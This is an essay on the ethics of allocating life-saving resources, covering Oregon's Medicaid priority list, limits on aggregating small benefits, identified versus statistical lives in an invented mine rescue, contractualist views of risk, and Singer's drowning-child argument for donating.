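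According to März, Holm and Schlander (2021), in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, Hadorn instead blamed the outcry on the list's violation of the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save an identified person in visible danger. But the list named no patients, and its order looks wrong even to someone thinking only about next year's unknown cases of appendicitis. The size of each patient's loss therefore seems to explain at least some of the outcry.

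Oregon withdrew the draft and started again. The commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, beginning with treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery, followed by maternity care, and ending with treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life. It considered effectiveness and cost only when ranking treatments within a category, and at the end the commissioners moved items "by hand" where the order still seemed wrong. The 1991 list had a correlation of +0.39 with the published estimates, so it was closer to a cost-effectiveness ranking than the withdrawn draft had been, even though the draft was meant to rank treatments that way.

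Haas and Hall observe that the new list's categories, taken literally, required the state to operate on everyone eligible for heart surgery before it funded a single hip replacement. The draft had allowed many small benefits to outweigh a large one, but the new list ruled this out however many there were.

The legislature drew its line at item 587 of more than 700. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying it undervalued the lives of disabled people, and the commission had to discard its survey results. The government approved a further version in March 1993, which took effect in February 1994. Bodenheimer found that the plan had added over 100,000 people to Medicaid within three years and that complaints about the list had become rare, partly because most of the treatments below the line did little good. No other state uses such a list. According to the Oregon Health Authority's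 *Benefit Update*, federal officials have told the state to phase out the legal waiver behind its list by 1 January 2027.

### Alice, Brian and Cody

The number of people helped can conflict with the number of years gained even when every patient is dying, and not only when deaths are compared with toothache, as they were in Oregon. Chappell imagines three patients who need the same rare drug. There is enough to save either Alice alone or both Brian and Cody. If that is all we know, saving two people looks better than saving one. But Brian and Cody also have cancer and would live only five more years each, while Alice would live twenty. Saving Alice would therefore add twice as many years of life as saving both of the others, though it would save half as many people.

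In *Saving Lives and Respecting Persons* (2010), Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein hold that the number of people saved matters as well as the number of years. In a passage that Chappell quotes, they say that saving five people for two years each preserves both ten "person-years" and five people, and that common sense, on reflection, values both. A choice between giving five more years to each of six people and six more years to each of five seems to support their view. The total is thirty years either way, so a sum of years cannot explain why helping the six seems better, but giving some weight to the number of people can.

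Bognar and Kerstein's view needs an exchange rate between people and years, and it is hard to find one that gives acceptable results. If helping one more person counts for as much as twelve extra years, Alice scores 20 + 12 = 32, and Brian and Cody score 10 + 24 = 34, so they get the drug. Chappell describes a choice between one more year for each of nine very old patients and ten more years for one young adult. At the same rate, the nine score 9 + 108 = 117 and the young adult 10 + 12 = 22. Choosing the nine would produce fewer years in total and give them to people who have already had far more, and Chappell finds no consideration in its favour. He allows that Bognar and Kerstein could add a principle that gives priority to the young and so overrides the score, but he thinks the example casts doubt on whether the number of people gives us any significant reason of its own.

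Chappell explains the preference for helping the six differently. Time is valuable for what people can do with it, and many of the things they care about take years. Five more years might let someone see a child through school or finish a large piece of work, while a sixth year might add little. The sixth person therefore loses far more by getting nothing than each of the other five loses by getting five years instead of six. For the same reason, he thinks that one year for each of thirty patients could well be worth less than five years for each of six. One extra second for each of a billion people adds up to more than thirty years, but hardly anyone would think it worth one young adult's life.

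Short extensions can also be worth more than their length suggests. Someone suddenly threatened with death by illness may badly want a few months to settle her affairs and say goodbye. Chappell accepts that this could justify giving some time to many people instead of a great deal to one. But this reason applies only to people who would otherwise die unexpectedly, so it doesn't make the number of people helped matter in itself.

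This is a good reply, but the example of the nine old patients makes it look stronger than it is, because they differ from the young adult in age as well as number. Suppose instead that we can give ten 30-year-olds one more year each, or give one of them ten more years. If one person gets all ten, they will already have outlived the other nine when they reach the later years, so anyone who gives priority to people who have lived less has a reason to spread the years out. Chappell says that such priority supports helping those who have lived least, not helping as many people as possible, but among people of the same age the two are equivalent.

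Fairness of this kind is unlikely to decide his original case. Suppose all three patients are the same age, and Brian and Cody would gain five years each while Alice would gain twenty. Brian and Cody have the stronger combined claim only if each of Alice's last fifteen years counts for less than a third as much as one of the first five years that each patient gains. Someone could believe that, but it is a strong claim to make about the years between 45 and 60.

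### Claims too small to add

Chappell can dismiss the billion seconds because a second is worth next to nothing to the person who gets it. He can't dismiss headaches as easily, because relief from a headache is worth something to everyone who has one. If such gains add up, curing enough headaches matters more than saving a life. To avoid that conclusion, several philosophers have put limits on when benefits to different people can be added together.

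The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injuries will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

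On Scanlon's theory, we must be able to justify our actions to each person, and each can object only on his own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony. A viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football, but her objection is no stronger because millions of others would miss it too. Comparing people one at a time, however, seems to leave no reason to save five strangers rather than one, the conclusion Taurek reached when he proposed tossing a coin. Scanlon answers that when one life is at stake on each side, the claims balance, and a second life on one side should break the tie. Otherwise the second person's presence would make no difference.

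Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), argues that some benefits are too small to break a tie. She considers a choice between saving one person and saving another while also curing a third person's sore throat. Adding up the benefits favours the second option. Kamm thinks the sore throat is an irrelevant good here, because the first person would otherwise have an even chance of rescue and should not lose it over something so slight, though a sore throat does matter when nothing worse is at stake. Bognar and Kerstein use this idea to rule out the billion seconds, but as Chappell notes, it does not rule out the single years of the nine old patients, because a year of life is not trivial.

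Alex Voorhoeve turned these judgments into a general rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and we should satisfy the greatest total strength of claims that count. To decide what is strong enough, Voorhoeve asks what each person may put ahead of a stranger's life. A woman may let a stranger die to keep her own leg, but not to avoid a headache. She therefore has little ground to complain if someone else refuses to let a stranger die to spare her the headache.

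If we set the threshold at one tenth for illustration and ignore how well off the patients are, the rule gives Alice the drug. Brian and Cody would each gain five years, a quarter of her twenty, so their claims count, but they total only ten years. Five such patients would gain 25 years in total and take priority over her. The 120 people who would each gain a month get nothing, and neither would 120,000 such people, because a month is less than a hundredth of ten years.

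Under the threshold, a claim a tenth as strong as the strongest one counts in full, but a very slightly weaker claim counts for nothing, however many people have it. Voorhoeve could make the boundary vague, but then it would be vague whether a million people with claims near it counted.

### Small steps from deaths to headaches

Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that even minor harms can add up to something worse than a death. He claims that it would be worse for many people to be paralysed than for one person to die. It would be worse still for a much larger number to suffer something slightly less bad than paralysis, and so on through lost limbs, broken bones and sprains down to mild headaches. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

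The same argument works with years of life. Most people would rather give 36 more years to each of five people than 40 more years to each of four. Suppose that at every further step we help a quarter more people and give each of them a tenth less time. After 91 steps in all, about 2.6 billion people gain one day each, and the original four die now. It is hard to say which step was wrong, because no step takes much from anyone compared with what it gives to others.

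A defender of limited aggregation can say that every step is an improvement but the end of the chain is still worse than the beginning. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), treats arguments like this one as a reason to doubt that a chain of improvements always ends in a better outcome than it started with. This is a serious drawback, since most reasoning about which outcomes are best assumes that it does. Voorhoeve's rule has the same result, as this invented example shows, again with a threshold of one tenth.

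| Option | People helped | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a life | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Save a foot each | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Prevent a broken ankle each | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The choices form a cycle. We should save the feet rather than the life, and protect the ankles rather than the feet. But we should save the life rather than protect the ankles, because a claim of 20 is too weak to count against one of 1,000.

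When all three options are open, the rule does give an answer. The ankles don't count because somebody's life is at stake, and we save the feet. But if the drug that would have saved the life is then spilled, only the feet and the ankles are left, and we have to treat the ankles instead. Whether we could have saved the dying patient therefore decides which of the other patients we help, even though she gets nothing either way. Beckstead and Ord raised the same objection to refusing to weigh disability.

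Voorhoeve accepts the switch. He argues that a competing claim to have one's life saved changes which other claims it is right to count, so the choice between feet and ankles is not really the same choice once the life can no longer be saved. That makes sense when we might save the life instead of the ankles. It is harder to see why the claim of a patient we will leave untreated anyway should stop us from counting the ankle claims, when the patient gains nothing from it.

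### Trouble with risk

Voorhoeve's rule also needs a way to measure the claim of somebody who only might die. Suppose a doctor can either remove a patient's 1-in-1,000 risk of death or cure 100 headaches. A claim to be saved from certain death has a strength of 1,000, so if we scale claims by probability, the patient's claim is 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1. Each headache claim has a strength of 0.2, which is more than a tenth of the patient's, so it counts, and together the 100 headaches outweigh the patient's claim by 20 to 1.

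That may be the right answer for one doctor. But if 10,000 doctors each follow the rule with different patients, they cure a million headaches and about ten people die. The same rule would forbid anyone to cure a million headaches in a single decision if ten people were certain to die as a result. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Joe Horton uses risk to argue that no partly aggregative view can be adequate.

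Refusing to scale claims by probability does not solve the problem. If even a one-in-a-billion risk of death gave someone as strong a claim as certain death, preventing any number of headaches could not justify taking that risk, and nobody should drive to a pharmacy to deliver aspirin. The rule could instead assess all 10,000 decisions together as one policy. But then what a doctor owes her patient would depend on how many doctors elsewhere were making similar choices, which she may have no way of knowing.

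### Accepting the total

Norcross concludes that we should accept full aggregation, including its implication that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He points out that a lower speed limit would prevent some deaths while slightly inconveniencing a great many drivers, and few people think that we must therefore adopt it. Each driver runs a small risk partly for her own convenience, so the case is less like Jones's than it first appears. Still, it shows that people already tolerate some trades of this kind.

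Those who accept full aggregation also distrust the intuition against it, because nobody can picture a billion headaches, and the thought of a billion feels much the same as the thought of a thousand. This is a reason to put little trust in any judgment that is supposed to hold however many people are affected. It has less force against Scanlon, who never asks anyone to imagine the total. He claims that no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's, which is as easy to see with ten viewers as with a billion.

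Giving extra weight to those who are worst off raises the number of small benefits needed to outweigh a large harm, but enough of them still would. If relieving Jones's pain counted a thousand times as much as it does in a plain sum, it would take a thousand times as many viewers to outweigh him, and a World Cup might have that many. A full aggregationist in Oregon could have blamed most of the 1990 list on bad data and argued that, at about $120 per QALY, the state should pay for both tooth caps and appendix operations. But if Hadorn's figures were right and the money ran out between the two, she would have to choose capping 150 teeth over one appendix operation.

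## Should a trapped person be left to die when the money would save more people elsewhere?

In this invented case, a miner called Owen is trapped underground and will die unless the government pays $10 million to dig him out. The rescue is sure to work. The government could instead spend the money on stronger roof supports in the region's other mines, where 1,000 people work. The supports would cut each miner's risk of dying in an accident from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent, so about ten of them would die instead of about fifteen. The safety budget covers only one of the two, and the other miners are all about Owen's age.

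The argument for leaving him to die has three premises:

1. Owen would lose no more by dying than each of the miners the supports would save.
2. Preventing five deaths is better than preventing one equally bad death, even if nobody knows whose deaths the five would be.
3. Officials should spend a fixed safety budget where it does the most good.

Limits on aggregation like Scanlon's don't help Owen, because there are deaths on both sides and the numbers then decide.

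Real rescues are seldom such clear tests of the argument. In 2010 Chile spent 69 days and between $10 million and $20 million rescuing 33 men from a mine at Copiapó, and its president said every peso was well spent. That is about $300,000 to $600,000 per man, far less than the $14.2 million the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, therefore asks what Chile should have done if only three men had been trapped.

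Owen is an identified person, someone we know to be in danger now. The five are statistical people, whoever the policy turns out to save. Nobody will learn who they were, because a miner who retires in good health cannot tell whether the supports saved him. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, doubts that names and faces matter as much as they seem to, since a ship lost at sea stirs the public whether or not there is a passenger list. It may matter more that somebody is in grave danger now. Whatever explains the public's reaction, officials need to know whether either fact justifies spending the money on Owen.

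### What governments pay to prevent a death

Linnerooth cites a comparison from 1963, when the US Air Force was spending $9 million per death prevented on an ejection capsule for its B-58 bomber, while about $1,100 would have prevented a death on the highway. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, is the best-known survey of such differences. It collected published analyses of 587 American measures that reduce the risk of early death, and revised the figures where possible to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year saved.

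| Kind of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

In 1996 Tengs and John Graham, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, used 185 of the measures to estimate that a better allocation of the same spending could save 60,200 more lives a year. The country could also save as many lives as before while spending $31.1 billion less a year.

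In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling attacked both figures. She pointed out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. They must therefore have treated at least 59 controls that the agency never imposed as at least partly in use, and moved the imaginary spending on them to better causes. Tengs answered that, according to experts they had interviewed, some of these controls might be partly in use anyway. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would volunteer to spend so much.

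She also objects that they discount future life-years by 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts for about an eighth of a year today, which makes measures against slow diseases such as cancer look poor value. Tengs (2002) replied to each of her criticisms in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*. But if Heinzerling is right about the 59 controls, the estimate of 60,200 is probably too high, because money that nobody was spending cannot pay for anything else. The range of costs in the 1995 survey also exaggerates the waste, because regulators never adopted nine of the ten most expensive measures.

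The survey also doesn't show that rescues were the main problem. It found the worst value for money in toxin control, which protects statistical people. Value for money can vary just as much within prevention and treatment. Ord (2019) reports in *The moral imperative toward cost-effectiveness in global health* that the best measure against HIV/AIDS does over a thousand times as much good for the same money as the worst.

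In a more recent study from England, Huseyin Naci and colleagues examined the new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* reports that the drugs produced 3.75 million QALYs for £75 billion, or £20,000 per QALY, and that existing services could have produced 5 million for the same money, or £15,000 per QALY. The conclusion depends heavily on the lower figure, since there would be no loss if existing services also cost £20,000 per QALY. Euronews (2024) adds that about 19.8 million patients received the drugs, and that the researchers did not trace the lost QALYs to any particular kind of care. Unlike the patients who gained, the people who lost out cannot be identified.

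The same issue arose in 2026 over a trade deal under which the NHS will pay more for medicines. *Trump drug deal set to cost £45bn and 229,000 lives* (Workers Revolutionary Party, 2026) reports an analysis in the *British Medical Journal*, which found that the deal would divert almost £45 billion from other services and probably cause more than 229,000 avoidable deaths in England by 2036. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate by the drug industry's trade body that NICE's higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year. These figures are hard to compare because one is for deaths and the other is for patients who might benefit, perhaps only slightly.

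### Is it murder to ignore opportunity cost?

Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder". The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had earlier asked Linnerooth whether departing from the most efficient allocation meant murdering statistical lives. The charge assumes that an official who pays for Owen's rescue can foresee about five more deaths in the other mines, and that those deaths will be as real as Owen's would have been. A factory owner who poisons a river cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know who would drink from it, so it seems the official cannot use that excuse either.

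But the factory owner kills people, while the official fails to prevent accidents. If failing to prevent a death were murder, an official who bought the roof supports would be murdering Owen. The charge would then apply to both options and give her no reason to prefer either. The charge is better understood as a reminder that both options have victims.

The charge is stronger when a health service takes money from a clinic that is already treating people, because those patients lose care they would otherwise have had. An expert commenting on Naci's study for the Science Media Centre (2024) suggested that policymakers have a duty to "do no harm to population health". But a health service also takes something from somebody when it moves money away from a poor use, and it could not correct its mistakes if it were never allowed to do so.

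### Refusing to put a price on lives

Many people would reject the comparison because they think no one should put a price on a life. Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, identifies two claims they might be making. One is that lives have absolute priority over other goods, so the option that saves more lives is always better, whatever it costs. Greaves replies that this leads to absurd public decisions. A government that accepted it would have to close every school and library if the money could prevent one more death.

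Absolute priority would not save Owen anyway. If the option that saves more lives is always better, the government should buy the supports.

The other claim is that lives and money are incomparable. On this view, if the choice is between three fewer road deaths and £4 million for other public services, neither option is better and they are not equally good. Greaves calls this a "mere refusal to face up to the issue", because the government still has to do one or the other. Someone could answer that a hard choice may have no right answer. But officials who refuse to compare lives with money can easily spend $5 million to prevent a death on one road while declining to spend $1 million to prevent one on another. Moving the $5 million to similar $1 million projects would save five people instead of one, which is better whatever a life is worth in money.

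### Why no sum may compensate for certain death

Traditional cost-benefit analysis appears to support rescuing Owen. It values a harm by the compensation the victim would accept to bear it. Most people will accept a tiny risk of death for a modest sum, but perhaps no sum would persuade someone to accept certain death. If so, abandoning Owen has an infinite cost, which exceeds the finite cost of leaving the other miners at slightly higher risk.

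Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, argues that this only shows that compensation is a bad measure. Money is worth less to people who will probably not live to spend it. Suppose that a woman's life is worth 100 units to her, that every extra $100,000 adds one unit while she is alive, and that money is worthless to her when she is dead. To accept a probability *p* of dying, she needs a payment worth *c* units, where

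> (1 − *p*) × (100 + *c*) = 100

The equation gives these payments:

| Risk of death | Expected loss, in units | Payment she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | $1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | $10 million |
| 90 per cent | 90 | $90 million |
| 99 per cent | 99 | $990 million |
| Certain | 100 | No sum is enough |

As her risk rises from 50 to 99 per cent, her expected loss roughly doubles, but the payment rises 99-fold. It rises faster because her chance of enjoying the money falls, while the value of her life stays the same.

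The measure also makes the value of a project depend on what people know. If building a dam will kill one of 10,000 similar workers, and each would accept the risk for $1,000, the death adds $10 million to the cost. If everyone knew which worker would die, the cost would be infinite, even though the same man would die. In a 1978 paper that Linnerooth quotes, Broome observed that officials who accept such a project know they would later reject it as "infinitely wrong".

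Economists responded by valuing only risks, and so came to speak of the value of a statistical life. Broome thinks they should have abandoned the measure instead. On his view, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as the death, so Owen's death is exactly as bad as one statistical death. He doesn't conclude that projects that cause deaths are always wrong, because a life has a large but finite value whether or not we know whose it is.

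### The rule of rescue

In a 1986 article on how to assess medical technology, the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save someone like Owen, even when this means saving fewer people. Those who invoke the rule in medicine compare a patient who needs a very expensive drug to a child down a well. Verweij gives the example of certain rare inherited diseases, for which enzyme treatment can cost up to €350,000 per patient a year.

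People may feel a duty they do not have, so the rule needs a justification. Verweij denies that sympathy can provide one. Most people sympathise more readily with an attractive mother of two than with an unemployed single man who has few friends, but a fair health service cannot favour her for that reason.

Verweij finds a better defence in solidarity. When a mining town refuses to give up on a trapped man, it shows his family that they are not facing the disaster alone. Sharing the burden this way is part of what makes the town a community, so the rescue has value beyond the life it saves. Verweij thinks abandoning the man to save money would threaten the community more than his death in the mine would.

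Verweij himself limits this defence. Solidarity is one value among others, so it does not justify spending everything on rescues. It also depends on how a community sees itself, and a town that would unite behind a trapped miner may not see a neighbour's rare metabolic disease as a threat to everyone. Above all, it favours people the community regards as its own, although a newcomer or a man nobody likes needs rescuing just as much. Verweij concludes that solidarity can support rescues from mines but should not decide which patients get expensive treatment.

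The argument is weaker than it looks even in the mine. The 1,000 other miners also belong to the community, and about five of their families will lose someone if the community pays for the rescue. If the miners had chosen before the accident between a fund that would rescue one of them and supports that would save five, each would have had a better chance of surviving with the supports. A community that cared about all its members would therefore have had good reason to choose the supports.

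### Is it unfair to concentrate risk on one person?

Owen faces certain death, while none of the others faces a risk above 1.5 per cent. Broome accepts an argument by the economist Peter Diamond that spreading a risk is fairer than concentrating it. On this view, it is better to expose 10,000 people to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each than to expose one person to certain death, though one death is expected either way. Broome treats fairness as separate from how much good an action does, and he thinks an option can be too unfair to choose even when it does the most good.

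This gives the government a reason to rescue Owen if the supports would save one life. It is much less clear that fairness is worth four additional deaths. Similar trade-offs arise without any identified victim. Linnerooth describes a planned power station whose managers can afford to reduce either large risks to its workers or much smaller risks to the many people who breathe its smoke. If cleaning the smoke would save more years of life, protecting the workers instead would spread risk more fairly but save fewer years. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses this as a general conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

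It also matters at what point we compare the risks. Before the tunnel collapsed, Owen may have faced the same risk as every other miner. If so, a policy of always buying supports would have treated all the miners alike, and Owen was unlucky rather than unfairly treated. Anyone who thinks fairness requires a rescue has to explain why only the risks people face today should count.

### Can we justify the choice to each person?

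Contractualism, the kind of theory that Scanlon defends, compares people's complaints one at a time. This may favour Owen, depending on whether we consider those complaints before or after we know what happens to people. Philosophers call these the *ex ante* and *ex post* versions of the view.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante version, which discounts each person's complaint by the probability of the harm. Owen can complain of certain death. Each of the others can complain only that the rescue leaves her with an extra 0.5 per cent risk of death, so her complaint is 1/200 as strong as his. Contractualists do not add complaints together, so on this view the government should rescue Owen.

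Frick supports this version with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, calculates that if a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. A parent who cared only about her own child would choose the risky vaccine. The ex post version forbids this choice, because about 1,000 children will die and each will have a stronger complaint than any child would have about a paralysed leg.

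This argument is attractive because it seems perverse to refuse every child what is best for her. But the ex ante version ignores how many people bear a risk. If a million miners worked in the other mines, the supports would prevent 5,000 deaths, yet no miner's complaint would be any stronger, so the government would still have to rescue Owen. Frick accepts that his view "goes too far" in a similar case with about twenty deaths at stake, and says we must then also consider the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory explains very little if we turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. Frick's addition also leaves Owen's case open, because he does not say how many deaths are enough.

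Rüger has another objection. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will shoot either at the last box or at the other 25. You must choose which, or he will kill them all. The last box is ordinary glass, so a shot will kill the person inside. The others are thick glass that will deflect the bullets but shatter, permanently disfiguring each hostage and lowering the value of her life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because 25 disfigurements do not add up to a death.

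If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the last one, a shot at that box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62. Shots at the other boxes give each hostage 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52. Under the ex ante version, you should therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the last box. Rüger thinks this is the kind of trade that contractualists set out to forbid, and it's hard to see why not knowing who is in the box should make it acceptable.

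The ex post version usually gives the opposite answer about the mine. The miners who would die without the supports each have as strong a complaint as Owen, since they too would lose their lives, so we should save the greater number. Verweij concludes that contractualism supports the rule of rescue only if we exclude the ex post perspective, and that its defenders have no good reason of their own for excluding it.

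Rüger points out that the ex post version does not treat an expected number of deaths as certain. In Frick's original example, the improvements would cut the risk of death for each of 100 miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average. But the chance that they would save at least two is only about 60 per cent, which may not be enough to outweigh a certain death. In Owen's case, the same calculation gives a 96 per cent chance that the supports would save at least two people, so the reply is of little help to him.

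The ex post version seems to forbid useful activities that carry a remote risk of death, such as the drive to deliver aspirin. Verweij, drawing on Elizabeth Ashford, considers people too poor to fly who die when an aircraft crashes on their city. Their complaint is stronger than any traveller's complaint about having to stay at home, so it seems we should ban most flights. Contractualists cannot reply that the benefits to millions of travellers outweigh a few deaths, because that would mean adding up benefits across people. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles tend either to amount to aggregation under another name or, if extended to ordinary risky conduct, to rule out all action.

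The ex ante version permits flying if the risk to each person is small enough. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this version cannot explain why the victims of a crash should receive compensation for the harm they suffer.

### Planning for rescues before anyone needs them

Verweij notices that the ex ante version also makes a patient's treatment depend on when the budget is set. If a health service sets its budget for expensive treatments in January, patients who are already ill have strong complaints and will get funding. Someone who develops the same disease in February was only a statistical person in January, so she may get nothing.

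Some philosophers would avoid this by dividing the work between institutions. Planners decide how many ambulances, drugs and intensive care beds to buy, and they rely mainly on cost-effectiveness, since everyone they might help is still a statistical person. Doctors then do what they can for the patient in front of them with whatever the planners have provided. For example, somebody makes a calculation similar to cost per QALY before a hospital buys a defibrillator, and the doctor who later uses it to restart someone's heart doesn't have to make one.

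The division between planners and doctors has exceptions. Planners can allow a higher cost per QALY for the most severe illnesses, as NICE did in 2009 for some treatments that extend life near its end. Doctors also keep costs in mind, and they stop trying to revive a patient when there is almost no chance of success. But patients can more easily trust a doctor who says a drug is unavailable than one who has just decided that they are not worth the price.

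This is a sensible way to run a hospital, and it explains why rescuers should not weigh costs during a rescue. It does not show that identified people have a stronger claim, because the planners who decide how much rescue to provide still give them no special priority. If the region's rescue team already has the equipment to reach Owen, it should start digging. But nobody has set aside the $10 million for rescues, so a minister has to decide whether to take it from the money for roof supports. If she finds the money whenever somebody is trapped, the planners' budget sets no real limit, but if she refuses, Owen dies because of a budget set before anyone knew he would need rescuing.

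## May you leave a drowning child in order to save more children with a donation?

The minister deciding about Owen has to spend the safety budget on somebody, but private people can keep their money, and most spend nearly all of it on themselves and their families. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that it is wrong to buy luxuries with money that could prevent a death, and that anyone who would pull a drowning child out of a pond is committed to agreeing. He weighs the price of a suit against the life of a child. But if the rescue would ruin a suit expensive enough to be sold to save several children, the same reasoning seems to favour leaving the child in the pond.

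### Singer's argument from the pond

Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By donating to aid agencies, you can prevent such suffering and death without giving up anything nearly as important.
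4. So if you don't donate, you are doing something wrong.

Singer defends the second premise with an example. On your way to work you see a toddler flailing in a knee-deep pond, with nobody else around. You can wade in safely, but you will ruin your new shoes and muddy your suit. Almost everyone thinks you must save the child, and Singer holds that the second premise best explains why.

Singer thinks it doesn't matter that a child dying abroad is far away or that many other people could help. If several bystanders were watching the toddler and doing nothing, you would still have to wade in. In *More Drowning Children*, Scott Alexander tests the appeal to distance with a surgeon who is operating remotely by robot on a patient in China when a medical student there starts to choke. Hardly anyone would accept distance as an excuse for ignoring the student.

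The conclusion demands much more than an occasional donation. In a passage that Timmerman quotes from *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer supposes you have just sent $200 to an agency that can save a child for that sum. He argues that you should not celebrate with champagne or a trip to the cinema, because the money you would spend, with a few other savings, would save another child. On his view, you must keep cutting back until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life, such as a decent education for your own children.

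Libertarians reject the second premise because they think we must not harm strangers but need not help them. That view would also let you walk past the child drowning in the pond. Other critics attack the third premise, that donations can prevent deaths. Neri, in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, a hostile review of a book about Singer's example, asks which charity the abolitionists should have donated to, since ending slavery took political action and ending poverty may too. But Singer's argument only requires that donations can prevent some deaths, and a bed net can stop a child from catching malaria this year whatever happens in politics.

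### What does it cost to save a life?

Singer's $200 was only an assumption, and it was far too low. In recent years GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, has estimated that preventing a death by donating to its top charities costs roughly $3,000 to $5,500.

A made-up example, much simpler than GiveWell's own calculation, shows how to arrive at such a figure. A charity hands out 1,000 bed nets at $6 each, and 300 children under five sleep under them for two years. The nets reduce these children's malaria deaths from 5 to 3 per 1,000 each year. The charity therefore prevents 300 × 2 × 0.002 = 1.2 deaths for $6,000, or one death per $5,000.

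Every number in the calculation is an estimate. If the nets wear out after one year instead of two, the cost per death prevented doubles to $10,000. The charity with the lowest estimated cost probably has a higher true cost, because an unusually low estimate is likely to contain errors in the charity's favour. The effect of the next donation may also differ from the average effect of past ones. If the charity has already reached the worst-affected villages, your donation will buy nets for places where fewer children would have died.

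These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they weaken Singer's conclusion much less. If preventing a death cost $50,000, ten times the estimate, a single holiday would no longer cost as much as saving a life, but a lifetime of expensive holidays still might.

### The price of a life and its worth

In a satirical essay, Alexander proposed replacing the dollar with the dead child as the unit of currency. One unit would be the amount needed to save one child, so shoppers would see on every price tag what else they could do with the money. At $5,000 per death prevented, a $40,000 car would cost eight dead children and a $1,000 phone would cost a fifth of one.

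The satire expresses opportunity cost vividly, but it doesn't show what a life is worth. In his essay *The Value of a Life*, Nate Soares rejects the inference that if $5,000 saves a child, a child's life is worth $5,000 and a car is worth eight lives. The price of saving a life depends on what threatens it and on how many cheap ways of helping are still unfunded, but the worth of a life depends on neither. Soares regards the gap between the low price and the high worth as a measure of how far the world still has to go.

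If donors paid for every cheap bed net, saving the next child might cost $100,000 instead of $5,000. The $40,000 spent on the car could then save only 0.4 children instead of eight, though neither the car nor the children would have changed. As with the sachet of salts, the low price of saving a child strengthens the case for paying it, but isn't a reason to value her at $5,000 when deciding how much to sacrifice for her.

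### How much must a rescuer give up?

Saving the child in the pond only ruins your suit, so the example doesn't show how much more you would have to sacrifice. *How Much for the Child?* (Barry 2012) calls this amount the required cost of a rescue. It asks what the required cost is for total strangers, leaving aside rescuers with special duties, such as those who have promised to look after the child. The answer matters for donations because Singer holds that our duty to people in absolute poverty is no weaker than our duty to the child in the pond. If Singer is right and you would have to give up your house to save the child in front of you, you might also have to give it up for a child abroad.

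However, a limit on the cost of each rescue would not stop Singer's argument from requiring you to give until you are poor. Suppose you need not spend more than $20,000 to save any one stranger. If saving a child abroad costs $5,000, each rescue is well under the limit, no matter how many you have already paid for. To avoid Singer's conclusion, you need a limit on the total you must give.

Timmerman argues that common sense includes such a limit. He thinks we judge the pond case as we do because we imagine it happening once. In his version, hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and will continue until she reaches the bank across the street. On her way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child. Pulling out one child takes five minutes, and once she enters the bank, all the remaining children will drown. In an hour she could save twelve children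 and would lose $2,400. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

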